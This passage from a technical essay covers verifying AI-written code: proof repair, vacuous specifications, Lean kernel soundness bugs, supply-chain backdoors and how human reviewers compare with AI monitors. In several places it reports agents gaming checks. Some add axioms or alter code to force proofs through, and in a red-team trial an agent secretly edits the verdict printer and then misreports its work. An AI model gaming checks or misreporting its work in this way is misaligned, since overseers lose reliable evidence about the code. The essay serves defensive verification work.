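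Larger proofs show a similar pattern, in which routine repairs are now quick but changes to the specification still take substantial work. The xv6 proof is about the compiled kernel, so almost any edit to the source moves addresses and breaks proofs in many places. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated the proof for new versions of the kernel 26 times. For the 25 updates they could measure, the median was 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts. The slowest took 12.2 hours because the new version added a check, which changed a specification as well as the addresses.

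*KVerus* (2026) describes a system that writes Verus proofs for Rust projects. Verus is a verifier whose behavior also changes quickly. The system passes Verus's error messages back to the model until the proof succeeds, and a person reviews the result before it enters the project. Proofs repaired this way need the same audit as new ones.

### What to do with an undecided result

In a large codebase, some checks will always end undecided, and under the strict rule those don't count as passes. The reviewer can retry the check, split the problem, ask for simpler code, give the problem to a person or reject the change. It makes sense to try the options that take the least effort first.

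**Retrying** takes only computing time, and a proof found on a late attempt is as good as any other. It can help with an SMT solver, whose success may depend on irrelevant details of the query. It helps less with a strong AI prover. Zhou and colleagues had agents attempt the same theorems ten times, and those with strong models performed fairly consistently. After two or three failures, another identical attempt is probably a waste of money.

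**Splitting** the problem takes more thought, because someone has to find suitable intermediate claims. Agents can do some of this. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) describes a prover that turns each obstacle into a separate lemma and never repeats a proof it has finished. It used about a tenth as many input tokens as a rival approach for a proof of similar size. In the xv6 project, however, agents sometimes added lemmas for days without getting closer to the goal, and the researchers had to discard the work and start again with a more precise goal. Setting a time limit and having a fresh agent review the plan both help.

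**Simplifying the code** gives the work to the model that wrote it, which seems fair if the model used a needlessly complicated method. The simplified code is often slower, though. In Rinard's experiment, the agent chose slower algorithms and data structures because they were easier to prove correct. On the benchmark that took longest to compile, the proved version of one optimization took about 165 times as long to run as the unproved version, and almost ten times as long even counting the time to check the output. The agent also repeatedly tried to make its optimizations do less. The reviewer has to check a simplified program from the beginning and confirm that it still does everything the developer asked for.

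**Giving the problem to a person** takes the most effort. The six hard statements in *lf-lean* took two and a half hours each on average, even though they came from a textbook. But a person may discover that the proof fails because the code is wrong. One agent working on the xv6 kernel could not prove a claim about the function that allocates new file records. The claim was false because another function had a bug that made a record available too early. In one attempt the agent changed the kernel's code to make the proof work, and in another it added an axiom.

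Experts have little time, so sorting the undecided cases helps. *PASDA* (2023) describes a tool that uses partial results to label them. In its experiments, the tool labeled 65 to 80 percent of these cases "maybe equal" and 10 to 25 percent "maybe different", and left the rest unknown. Reviewing the "maybe different" cases first makes sense when faults are accidental. But "maybe equal" must not count as a pass, because a well-hidden trigger leaves the programs equal on almost all inputs and would probably get that label.

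**Rejecting the change** takes no further work, but what the project loses depends on the change. A compiler that can't confirm an optimization can discard it and keep the slower code, which still works. Refusing a new feature makes users wait, while refusing a security fix leaves a known hole open, so it is worth paying for an expert much sooner when the change is a security fix.

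## Checking what a passed proof leaves out

When a proof checker accepts a proof, it confirms that the theorem follows from the definitions. The reviewer still has to check whether the theorem constrains the code at all, whether it captures what the user wanted, what the proof assumes, and whether the computer will run the program that the theorem describes. It makes sense to work in that order, because the later checks are pointless if the theorem doesn't constrain the code.

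### Accepted proofs without a postcondition

The verifier Dafny can accept a program that has no postcondition, which is a statement of what the program should return. Dafny then proves only basic facts, such as that the program stops and never reads outside an array.

In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They reproduced an earlier pipeline in which a language model solves programming exercises in Dafny and a compiler turns the solutions into Python. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote ten solutions to each exercise in three collections. The shares in the table's last two columns are out of the solutions that Dafny accepted. A postcondition counts as tied to the specification if it names a predicate or function that the specification defines.

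| Collection | Accepted by Dafny | Any postcondition | Postcondition tied to the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 92.2% | 10.6% | 2.3% |

The prompt never asked for a postcondition, and its worked example has none. The example instead lists expected results, which Dafny assumes during the proof and tests only when the program runs. Vempaty and colleagues therefore criticize the acceptance rate as a measure, not the pipeline. The last column also isn't the share of meaningful proofs. For example, the postcondition "the result is 2 * x" fully specifies a doubling function but doesn't count as tied because it names no predicate.

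Most of the code was right. On HumanEval, 92.6 percent of the solutions passed the basic tests. But the evidence that the solutions are correct comes from those tests, and "99.1 percent verified" adds very little to it.

A script can find missing postconditions in less than 10 milliseconds per component. When Vempaty and colleagues first ran such a script on their own pipeline, about 27 percent of the components Dafny had accepted failed the check. This is a rough figure from an internal audit.

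An equivalence theorem proves nothing about the code if it covers no inputs, so the reviewer should use a solver to find an input that it covers. It also helps to replace the candidate with a program that always returns 0 and confirm that the proof fails.

### A maximum function that returns 0

A postcondition that names a predicate can still be nearly worthless. In this example, adapted from Vempaty and colleagues, the function should return the largest number in a list:

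```
predicate MaxCorrect(nums, result):
    result >= 0

method Max(nums) returns (result)
    ensures MaxCorrect(nums, result)
    result := 0
```

For the list 5, 3, 7, the function returns 0. The postcondition requires only that 0 ≥ 0, so the proof succeeds. A reviewer who reads the name `MaxCorrect` but not its definition may well assume that the function is correct.

One remedy is to run the specification itself on answers that somebody knows to be right or wrong. Post2Exe, a check that comes with a benchmark of Rust exercises, turns the postcondition into a small program and confirms that it accepts the right answers and rejects the wrong ones. For the list 5, 3, 7, different wrong answers expose different weaknesses:

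| Postcondition | 7 (right) | 0 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The result is at least 0 | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| The result is at least as large as every number | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |
| The result is in the list | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| Both of the last two | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |

Only the last row specifies a maximum. If 0 had been the only wrong answer, the second and third rows would have passed too.

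Testing a specification against known wrong answers is much less useful when the gap is deliberate. Suppose an agent specifies the fee function as "if the account is not 7305918264410937526, the fee is `amount` / 100". This specification rejects every wrong fee on every other account, so the test would find the gap only if it tried the exempt account.

If each input should have exactly one right result, a solver can search for the gap directly. It looks for an input x and two different results, r₁ and r₂, such that

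spec(x, r₁) and spec(x, r₂) and r₁ ≠ r₂

For the weakened fee specification, the search returns the exempt account with any two fees. If no such input exists, the specification allows at most one result for every input, although that result may be wrong. The search is no use for specifications that deliberately allow several answers, such as one that accepts a list of matches in any order. A specification that requires full equivalence with a reference passes this test automatically if the reference always gives one result.

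### Verified code that failed its tests

Vempaty and colleagues' pipeline rejects any component whose postcondition isn't tied to the specification. They tested it on two collections of Rust exercises and ran the fully verified solutions against tests the model had not seen. In one collection, 124 of 1,080 solutions failed (11.5 percent), and in the other, 229 of 1,545 (14.8 percent).

Vempaty and colleagues treat these figures only as a proxy for weak specifications. An error in the translation from Dafny to Rust or a faulty test could also have caused a failure, although a weak specification is the obvious explanation. The figures may also be too low, because correct code can pass its tests even if its specification is weak. In the second collection, 1,316 verified solutions passed their tests, but only 535 of them (41 percent) also passed a stricter set of checks that included Post2Exe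 and a comparison of preconditions.

A specification can also look right and mean something else. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, tested this on Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0. A misworded version of the conjecture can exploit this by asking for primes p and q with

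(p + q) − n = 0

instead of p + q = n. The primes 3 and 3 then satisfy the statement for every even n from 6 upwards. For n = 20, for example, 6 − 20 counts as 0. All six kernels in an online checking service accepted the proof, and they were right to, because the statement as written is true. Simply evaluating it at n = 20 would have exposed the problem.

The safest statement is one that other people wrote and examined before anyone tried to prove it. Levent Alpöge's AI-written proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, has 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that nobody had to read them all because the statement was already part of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and experts had vetted it. Volunteers copied the statement into a file that imports only Mathlib, and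 two independent tools, including comparator, confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly that statement. For an equivalence theorem, a protected copy of the statement and the reference program can serve the same purpose.

Most software has no specification that experts have already vetted, so someone has to review a new one. In the zero-trust project, Philipp locked each specification after a review in which agents searched for counterexamples and a human checked the intent. One specification, which defined the meaning of the intermediate language that the Rust verifier Verus uses, failed four of its six reviews. In the fourth round, the reviewers built a complete exploit. Two programs read a specially made symbol differently, so the system certified a false claim. The project's list of attacks also includes a backdoor that the specification permits, and the only defense listed against it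 is reviewing the specification.

### A short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

The next check is for assumptions the proof has added. A normal Lean proof relies on at most three standard axioms, and the command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on.

Some additions are easy to overlook because they look like ordinary proof steps. The command `native_decide` settles a claim by compiling a calculation to machine code, running it and accepting the answer. This is convenient for long calculations, but it adds the compiler to the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for the proof to mean what it seems to.

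*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a fault in a Lean function that cuts a piece out of a text. For a one-byte piece at an astronomically large position, the function's logical definition gives an empty text, but the compiled version returned the entire original text. Lean could therefore prove both that the piece was empty and that it wasn't, and any statement follows from a contradiction. Trail of Bits used this to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem. The same fault could have been used just as easily to "prove" that a candidate program equals its reference when it doesn't.

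`native_decide` added a fourth entry to this proof's axiom list, so a reviewer who ran the command would have caught it. Sutherland (2026) confirmed in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that that proof's five main theorems depend only on the three standard axioms, and that none of its 175,187 modules declares another.

### Bugs in the proof checker

A list of axioms doesn't help if the kernel accepts a false proof. Lean's developers had seen very few such bugs until 2026, when AI models became good at finding them. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) credits the discovery of one, fixed on July 22, to a researcher working with GPT-5.6 Sol.

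Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem about whole numbers, produced with AI help. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) explains how it worked. When the kernel processed certain nested data types, it dropped any arguments that the type never used, and so never fully checked them. The proof hid a meaningless expression in such an argument and derived a contradiction from it. A second kernel, nanoda, which a different programmer wrote in Rust, did check these arguments, but Kumar used a week-old version with an unrelated bug that made it accept the hidden expression. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), comparator did not protect against the kernel bug either.

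More bugs followed in August. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) describes one caused by a shortcut. The kernel stored which expressions it had found equal, and if a equaled b and b equaled c, it treated a and c as equal without testing them. Its equality test sometimes misses true equalities, so the result for the same two expressions could depend on what the kernel had tested before. OpenAI's internal models found this fault, and an OpenAI agent used it to construct two different false proofs.

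Experts disagree about how much a second checker helps. Paulson (2026) wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* on July 30 that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Paulson created Isabelle, which by default doesn't store proofs for others to check. Two days later, de Moura reported that OpenAI had helped find several more kernel bugs and that the independent checker nanoda caught all of them. In August, nanoda caught both proofs that used the shortcut but accepted a false proof that used another bug. A second checker is therefore worth running, but it can share a mistake with the first. The checker lean4lean also had the Collatz bug because its author had copied that part from the official kernel's design.

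Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, says he has never seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody told it to. The risk from an ordinary coding agent therefore looks small for now, but an attacker can tell a model to look for such exploits. Switching to another proof assistant wouldn't remove the danger. Breitner notes that others have had bugs too, and Rocq's developers keep a public list of its past critical bugs. It is better to run several up-to-date checkers and to recheck old proofs whenever one of the checkers gets a soundness fix.

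Lean's developers have also begun to verify the checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a kernel that Claude wrote in Lean under close human supervision. Claude also proved that con-leche is consistent, which rules out accepting a proof of a contradiction. The official kernel checked that proof, so some circularity remains, and the compiler could still introduce an error. The team therefore had AI translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation refines the original checking algorithm. The Lean and Rust compilers are very unlikely to introduce the same error.

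Con-leche checks all of Mathlib, about 2.5 million lines, in about 100 seconds on eight threads. De Moura says that checking with external kernels doesn't yet scale to the largest projects, and some Lean users are proposing libraries of more than a billion lines.

### Checkers for solver answers

Certificates can also remove the need to trust an SMT solver. In Philipp's project, completed in November 2026, agents extended z3 to write a certificate whenever it determines that a formula from the verifier Verus has no solution.

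A simple example has three assumptions: a equals b, p is true of a, and p is false of b. The certificate records the rule that equal inputs give equal outputs, the conclusion that p is also true of b, and the contradiction with the third assumption. If z3 can't justify a step, it has to mark it as a hole, and a certificate that needs a hole always fails.

Two programs then check each certificate. Isabelle generated one from a theory with a soundness proof, and agents wrote the other in Rust and verified it with Verus. The project applied this to all 3,726 solver queries that Verus makes for 20 Rust packages, including the checkers. Both programs accepted the certificates for 3,710 queries. The other 16 involve arithmetic on individual bits and went through a separate verified chain. Checking took about 22 minutes, roughly as long as Verus had needed for the proofs.

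These results show that the method is practical to run, but the agents designed the certificate format for this kind of query, so it could cover less of other people's code. The method also still assumes that the first stages of Verus, which translate Rust into Verus's intermediate language, are correct.

Philipp then planted defects to see which would get through. The verified checkers rejected all five false certificates for true-or-false formulas. But of 17 defects aimed at the tools around the checkers, such as edits to a locked specification, hidden assumptions and tests that tested nothing, 14 got through. After repairs, Philipp reran only the attacks that the repairs addressed, and none got through. In an earlier trial, an agent told to attack the system changed the function that prints the verdict, then reported that it had created nothing. A reviewer should therefore compare the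 files with the last trusted copy rather than rely on an agent's summary.

### A 156-byte file that breaks a verified program

Even a correct proof of the right theorem covers only part of the software that runs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) explains the two faults that a Claude agent found near the verified compression code in lean-zip.

The first fault is in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes of memory. The header of a 156-byte ZIP file can list the size of its contents as 2^64 − 1 bytes, the largest 64-bit number. Adding 24 wraps around to 23, so the runtime reserves 23 bytes and then allows a read of up to 2^64 − 1 bytes into that space. Every version of Lean 4 up to that date had the fault. Lean's proofs assume that the runtime is correct, so no theorem about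 lean-zip could have exposed it.

The second fault is in lean-zip's unverified archive parser, which tries to reserve as much memory as the header specifies, so a tiny file whose header specifies several exabytes crashes the program.

Both faults are probably accidents, but an untrusted author who knows which code the theorems cover would put hidden behavior in the code they don't. The reviewer needs a list of every file that goes into the finished program without a proof, and a person should read those files first.

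### The XZ Utils backdoor

The program that users install can also differ from the source code that people examined. In March 2024, Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression package that most Linux systems include. Somebody using the name Jia Tan had contributed to the project for more than two years and become one of its maintainers.

The malicious code was in the public repository, disguised as compressed test files, but the script that activated it was only in the release files, which Linux distributions download to build their packages. During the build, the script extracted the code and added it to the compression library. On some distributions, the SSH server loads this library, so anyone with a secret key could run commands on the computer without logging in. Freund noticed because SSH logins had become about half a second slower.

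A proof about the compression code in the repository would have succeeded but would not have helped. The script added the malicious code only if it found signs of a Debian or RPM package build for 64-bit Linux on Intel-compatible processors, so a developer who compiled the release by hand would probably have got a library without it.

Reproducible builds are a partial defense. A build is reproducible if anyone who uses the same source and the same tools gets the same file, bit for bit. Outsiders can then confirm that a published program came from the published source. Philipp's project uses reproducible builds, and a separate agent rebuilds everything from a clean state and compares the results.

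Reproducible builds alone would not have stopped the XZ backdoor, because everyone who built from the release files would have reproduced it. The reviewer also has to confirm that the release files match the source the proof covers. Build scripts and binary test files need the same scrutiny as program code, because a coding agent often has permission to edit them.

The compiler is another risk. In 1984, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described a compiler that inserts a backdoor into the login program and into later versions of itself, though neither program's source code shows it. A reproducible build with that compiler reproduces the backdoor. A proof about the machine code, like the ones in Anthropic and Theorem's project, avoids this problem. The reviewer then only has to compare hashes to confirm that the file users install is the one in the theorem.

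### Timing leaks and hardware

An equivalence check that leaves out timing would let a model replace a safe function with this one, which checks a 16-byte access token:

```
check(token, guess):
    for i in 0 to 15:
        if token[i] != guess[i]:
            return false
    return true
```

Each correct byte at the start of the guess makes the function run slightly longer. An attacker can try all 256 values for the first byte, keep the one that takes longest, and do the same for the next byte. That requires at most 4,096 guesses (16 × 256), while guessing the whole token at once could require 2^128. Other delays hide the difference, so a real attack has to repeat each measurement many times, but it can still be practical.

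A safer version returns the same results but always compares all 16 bytes before it answers.

For code that handles secrets, the reviewer should extend noninterference to timing, so that the program must take the same branches and access the same memory addresses in the same order whatever the secret is. The function above violates this because the number of loop steps depends on the token. Ideally, the reviewer should check the machine code, since a compiler can undo a programmer's precautions. In 2024, the company PQShield found that some versions of the Clang compiler had turned code written to avoid branches, for the encryption scheme ML-KEM, into code that branches on a secret bit.

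Hardware also limits what a proof about code can guarantee. The Spectre attacks, published in 2018, exploit the way processors save time by predicting whether a condition is true and running instructions before the condition has been checked. The processor discards the results if the prediction was wrong, but traces remain in its fast memory. A program that provably never reads outside an array can therefore still leak data from outside it. In another attack, Rowhammer, a program reads one row of memory cells so often that bits flip in neighboring rows. Philipp's threat model leaves out attacks on hardware, and the proofs about open-source libraries likewise assume that the processor works correctly. This assumption is reasonable for a fee calculation on a company's own server but much less safe for encryption keys on a machine that also runs strangers' programs.

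### Whether to call software "verified"

Proofs come with so many conditions that some people who work on verification want to stop calling software "verified". Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, proposes naming the properties that have been proved instead. When verification took years of expert work, researchers risked their reputations by proving something trivial, and other experts examined the result closely. Keles guesses that AI has increased the amount of "formally verified" software about a thousandfold, far more than those experts can examine.

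Keles also argues that a test failure is easier for people to check than a proof. Anyone can read a bug report and reproduce the bug, but a proof makes a claim about every input, and one wrong definition can invalidate it. Other critics add that formal code can be written as carelessly as any other code. An agent may define a term so that the theorem becomes trivial, or prove something about a simplified copy of the program that leaves out the complicated parts where the bugs were.

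Mathematicians have run into the same problem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to interpret that claim, discusses 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, about 45 percent of which came with Lean code. The post treats this code as valuable evidence only after it has been tested, and in many cases nobody had yet done that systematically.

Defenders reply that a short specification is easier to review than a long program. Philipp argues that if a machine checks the code against the specification, people need to review only the specification. For the fee function, the specification is one equation, and it stays one equation even if the code grows to thousands of lines. A reviewer who misses one altered account in a long program would probably notice it in the equation.

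The reply is convincing only if the specification is short. The specifications and processor description that the libsignal proofs rely on are longer than most people can read carefully. For some software, such as a user interface, Keles doubts that any single notion of correctness exists. Vempaty and colleagues' results also show that agents may supply no useful specification unless somebody insists on one.

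Keles's proposal would take little effort to adopt. Instead of "verified", the report on a new version of the fee function could read:

> The proof shows that the new version returns the same fee as the March release for every account and every amount of zero or more. It uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and three kernels accepted it. It assumes, without checking, that the Lean description of both versions, the compiler, the runtime and the processor are correct. It does not cover negative amounts, running time, network traffic or the build scripts.

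## How human reviewers and AI monitors compare

An equivalence check can't settle every change, because some changes are meant to alter what the program does and some checks are inconclusive. People and AI monitors can both review these changes. AI monitors are models that read code and flag anything suspicious, and many companies already use them as automatic code reviewers.

| | Human reviewer | AI monitor | Equivalence check |
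|---|---|---|---|
| Can notice | Anything the reviewer understands, including a request that makes no sense | Anything the model recognizes as suspicious | Any difference from the reference, within the chosen scope |
| Misses a fault when | The reviewer is tired, rushed or looking for something else | The code looks normal, or judging it takes knowledge the model lacks | The reference has the same fault, or the fault lies outside the scope |
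| Typical false alarm | A question that the author can answer | A plausible warning that somebody has to investigate | A harmless difference, usually with an input that shows it |
| Main cost | Working time | Computing, plus the time people spend on its warnings | Computing, plus the time to set up the check |
| Shares the author's mistakes | Sometimes | Often, if both models learned from similar data | Only through the reference or the specification |

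### Knowing what the code is for

A person may know things about a program that aren't in its code. Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* describes a crash in Vendetect, a tool that finds code one project has copied from another. A user who hit the crash asked Claude to fix it. Claude blamed a function that calls itself repeatedly, since such functions can run out of memory, and rewrote the function, after which the crash disappeared.

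The reviewer, who had written the tool, at first found this explanation plausible but knew that the function never called itself more than a few times. The new version produced no results. The crash actually happened because the user's project contained two files whose names differed only in capitalization, which a Mac normally treats as the same file.

An equivalence check between the old and new functions would have exposed the broken rewrite, but it could not have shown that the original function wasn't causing the problem. An AI monitor could have found that out only if it had looked beyond the function or someone had written down what the reviewer knew.

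### What people find in a code review

Two experiments have measured how often developers notice planted security flaws. In *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), 150 people, most with at least three years of professional experience, reviewed 160 lines of Java that register users on a website. The code had two flaws. It wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file if the database reported an error, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, a hash function that attackers can break quickly.

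| Instructions | Found the password in the log | Found the weak hash function |
|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Look for security flaws | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| Look for security flaws, with a general checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| Look for security flaws, with a checklist for this code | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

Telling reviewers to look for security flaws raised the share they found from 12 to 54 percent, or to about four and a half times the original share. Braz and colleagues describe the improvement as eightfold, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Adding checklists produced no significant further improvement.

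The only person who noticed the log unprompted worked at a bank that warns its staff about such logs. People who spent longer on the review were more likely to find this flaw. Time had no clear effect on whether they found the weak hash function, probably because a reviewer must already know that MD5 is weak.

An earlier experiment by the same group, *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), found that developers were much more likely to notice a familiar kind of flaw. Of 80 developers, 52 (65 percent) noticed an SQL injection, a well-known flaw in which text typed by a user becomes part of a database command. Another 66 developers reviewed code that failed to check a quantity supplied by the user, and only 14 (21 percent) noticed. The researchers then told everyone who had missed the flaw that the code contained one, after which 13 of the remaining 28 found the SQL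 injection, but only 7 of the remaining 52 found the unchecked quantity.

The results with a prompt are more relevant, because anyone reviewing untrusted code should already be looking for flaws. Even with the prompt, many people missed well-known kinds of flaw in a short piece of code, and an exemption for one account isn't on any standard list of flaws. The participants also reviewed only one change each, and people who review dozens a day would probably do worse.

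Code reviews at real projects also miss many bugs. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a finding by Kononenko and colleagues that 54 percent of code reviews at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, missed bugs in approved changes.

### How much of the code people still read

All of these people were at least reading the code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes at least 75 percent of their new code. It also found that, up to June 2026, leading open-source AI projects were producing more code while people wrote fewer review comments per line. Code from accounts that run many automated agents received far fewer still.

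Comments are an imperfect measure, because a reviewer can read code carefully and have nothing to say. But some people at the leading AI companies say they rarely read code now. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Another OpenAI researcher, who writes under the name roon, thinks people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

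People may also be getting worse at reviewing. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned a new programming library. Those who used AI understood the library less well and were worse at reading and debugging code.

### How often AI monitors find bugs

An AI monitor can read every change, however many there are. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) measured how many bugs monitors find. The study used 1,000 past changes to 98 open-source projects, each with a bug that people had found and fixed during the original review or after the change was in use. The monitors could explore the project but had restricted internet access, and nobody told them there was a bug. A monitor succeeded if the bug was among the five problems it ranked as most serious.

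The best monitor used Claude Opus 5 and found 71.9 percent of the bugs. Five months earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 was tested as the state of the art and found 47.7 percent. Newer models have appeared since, so current monitors may well do better.

Monitors' detection fell by up to 25.5 percent on 800 changes from one large company's private code. Far more of the bugs there depended on code outside the change, and Yang and colleagues also point out that the models cannot have seen this code in training. On the public projects, monitors found fewer bugs in large changes and in changes that fixed other bugs. The monitors rarely ran the code, and even the best one did so in fewer than a tenth of its steps.

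Some monitors also treated misleading comments or descriptions of a change as accurate. That is a serious weakness when the author is untrusted, because the author writes both. It makes sense to run the monitor a second time without the comments and description.

Other tests give very different rates. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found that even the strongest systems they tested detected only about a third of known defects, and Google's commercial Gemini Code Assist detected 8.1 percent. In *CyberDual* (2026), three AI reviewers caught 85, 88 and 91 percent of the working security flaws planted in routine maintenance of C and C++ libraries. The tests used different code, bugs and scoring, so a company can't assume any of these rates applies to its own projects. Yang and colleagues recommend that developers build a similar test from past bugs in their own code.

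### Asking a model whether behavior changed

An AI monitor can also try to judge whether two versions of a program behave the same, as an equivalence checker does. Oliveira, Ribeiro and Gheyi (2026), in *Detecting Behavioral Changes in Python Refactoring Implementations with Foundation Models*, tested this on 217 changes made by Rope, a conventional refactoring tool. A human expert and the model saw only the textual diff. The expert judged that 64 of the changes altered behavior.

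The researchers asked gpt-oss-20b, a small model that runs on an ordinary desktop computer, about each change three times and took the majority answer. Its recall was 0.91 and its precision was 0.67. It caught about 58 of the 64 changes it should have flagged and wrongly flagged about 29 of the 153 harmless ones.

One change it exposed involved a list that converts every string it stores into a special `Word` object. Rope removed the method that converted strings added several at a time. The program still ran without errors, but it stored those strings as plain strings. In total, Oliveira and colleagues reported 13 distinct bugs to Rope's developers, who accepted 12.

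A stronger model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, caught all 64 changes but also flagged 133 of the 153 that the expert considered harmless. It cleared only 20, leaving a person to read 197 of the 217. Many of its warnings were reasonable in principle. One, for example, was that code elsewhere in the project might replace a newly added method with its own version. The expert ignored such possibilities because the diff showed no sign of them. An equivalence check that included the rest of the project could determine whether any such code exists.

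The results come from one project and one expert, and 52 of the 64 harmful changes came from the same kind of refactoring. In *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations*, Oza, Govil and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test, CETBench, based on solutions to programming contests. They applied one to five small rewrites to pairs of programs. Some rewrites are harmless, such as renaming a variable everywhere. Others break the program, such as reversing a condition without swapping its two branches.

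The table shows the results for pairs that were identical before the rewrites:

| Model | Said "different" after a breaking rewrite | Said "equivalent" after harmless rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 30.5% | 98.0% |
| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 90.5% | 98.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 93.0% | 90.5% |

The newer models did much better, but GPT-5.1 still missed 7 percent of the broken programs. The contest's ordinary tests would have caught all the programs it missed, because Oza and colleagues included a broken program only if it failed at least one of those tests.

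GPT-5.1 had much more trouble when the original programs solved the same problem in different ways. It recognized 57.1 percent of these pairs as equivalent before harmless rewrites and 54.8 percent after, so the rewrites weren't the main cause. Across all pairs, with equivalent and non-equivalent pairs weighted equally, rewriting lowered its accuracy only from 84.7 to 83.9 percent. The word "brittle" in the paper's title therefore fits the older, smaller models better than the newer ones.

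Oza and colleagues also read some of the models' explanations. In many cases when a model correctly classified two programs as different, its explanation cited the difference in method and missed the rewrite that had broken one of them. A reviewer who relied on that explanation would look in the wrong place, a problem that a solver's counterexample doesn't have.

### Mistakes that monitors share with the author

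Suppose two monitors each miss 30 percent of bugs. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the same bug 9 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.3), but if they miss exactly the same bugs, the pair still misses 30 percent. Likewise, a model reviewing code written by a similar model catches fewer bugs if it tends to overlook the same mistakes the first model did.

Zietsman (2026), in *The Specification as Quality Gate*, ran small tests for shared blind spots. Claude reviewed code by Claude that contained textbook mistakes, such as a loop that stops one step early, and found every bug in every attempt. Mistakes about specialized rules were harder to find. To test these, Zietsman gave Claude, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini and Amazon Q, which also runs on a Claude model, five functions that each broke a rule from a field such as aviation or medicine.

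One function swapped the fuel reserves that jet and piston aircraft must carry. Gemini detected this error in all five attempts, and the other three tools never did. Claude's output gave the swapped values as the official rule. Another function accepted the external cause of an injury as a patient's main diagnosis, which medical coding rules forbid. None of the four tools detected this error in any attempt.

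Executable examples of the right behavior exposed all five bugs, but this was an easy test because Zietsman's examples targeted exactly those bugs. The results show that models can share a blind spot, but five functions are too few to estimate how often they do.

In a simpler example from Trail of Bits, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each translated a C function that adds 1 to a number, and all three produced the same Python code. None of them mentioned that a C integer can overflow and a Python integer can't, though nobody had asked them to look for differences.

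*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 142 studies, found that most proposed defenses for AI-assisted programming rely on a model's judgment. If the judging model resembles the model that wrote the code, adding more of these defenses may help less than their number suggests.

People and models seem to miss fewer of the same bugs. In Yang and colleagues' test, the best monitor found 64.2 percent of the bugs that people had noticed only after accepting the change. A monitor is therefore worth running even on code a person has already reviewed.

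An equivalence check doesn't depend on what a model has learned. If the reference had the right fuel reserves, the check would flag the swapped ones, whatever the author believed.

### Asking for a counterexample instead of a review

A model may find a bug it missed in an ordinary review if someone gives it a precise property to check. Category Labs reports several such cases from its work on the Monad blockchain. Monad accepts transactions before running them, so it reserves part of every user's balance to ensure that each transaction's fee can be paid. One draft design let users change the size of this reserve. For a short period after an increase, the system could accept a transaction whose fee the user would be unable to pay.

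| Model | Ordinary review | Work with proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Missed the bug | Found it while attempting a proof |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Missed it and reported bugs that did not exist | Found it after reading a proof about an older design |
| GPT-5.4 | Found it | Not reported |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Found it | Not reported |

In repeated ordinary reviews of the finished C++ code, Opus 4.8 missed a bug that had crashed a computer on Monad's test network. Category Labs then gave the model a formal specification and asked it to outline a proof, and it wrote a false one. When asked explicitly for a case that violates the specification, the model found the bug.

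Category Labs says that agents sometimes spend days trying to prove a false property but quickly find a counterexample when asked for one. It therefore asks agents for counterexamples first and attempts a proof only when they can't find any.

This account comes from one company, Category Labs, and is not a controlled comparison. The company already knew about the bugs, ran only a few trials, and says its sample is too small for firm conclusions. Opus 4.8 found the reserve bug without help, so better models may need less of this kind of prompting. Asking for a counterexample takes little effort, though, so it is still worth trying on any unproved change that has a written specification.

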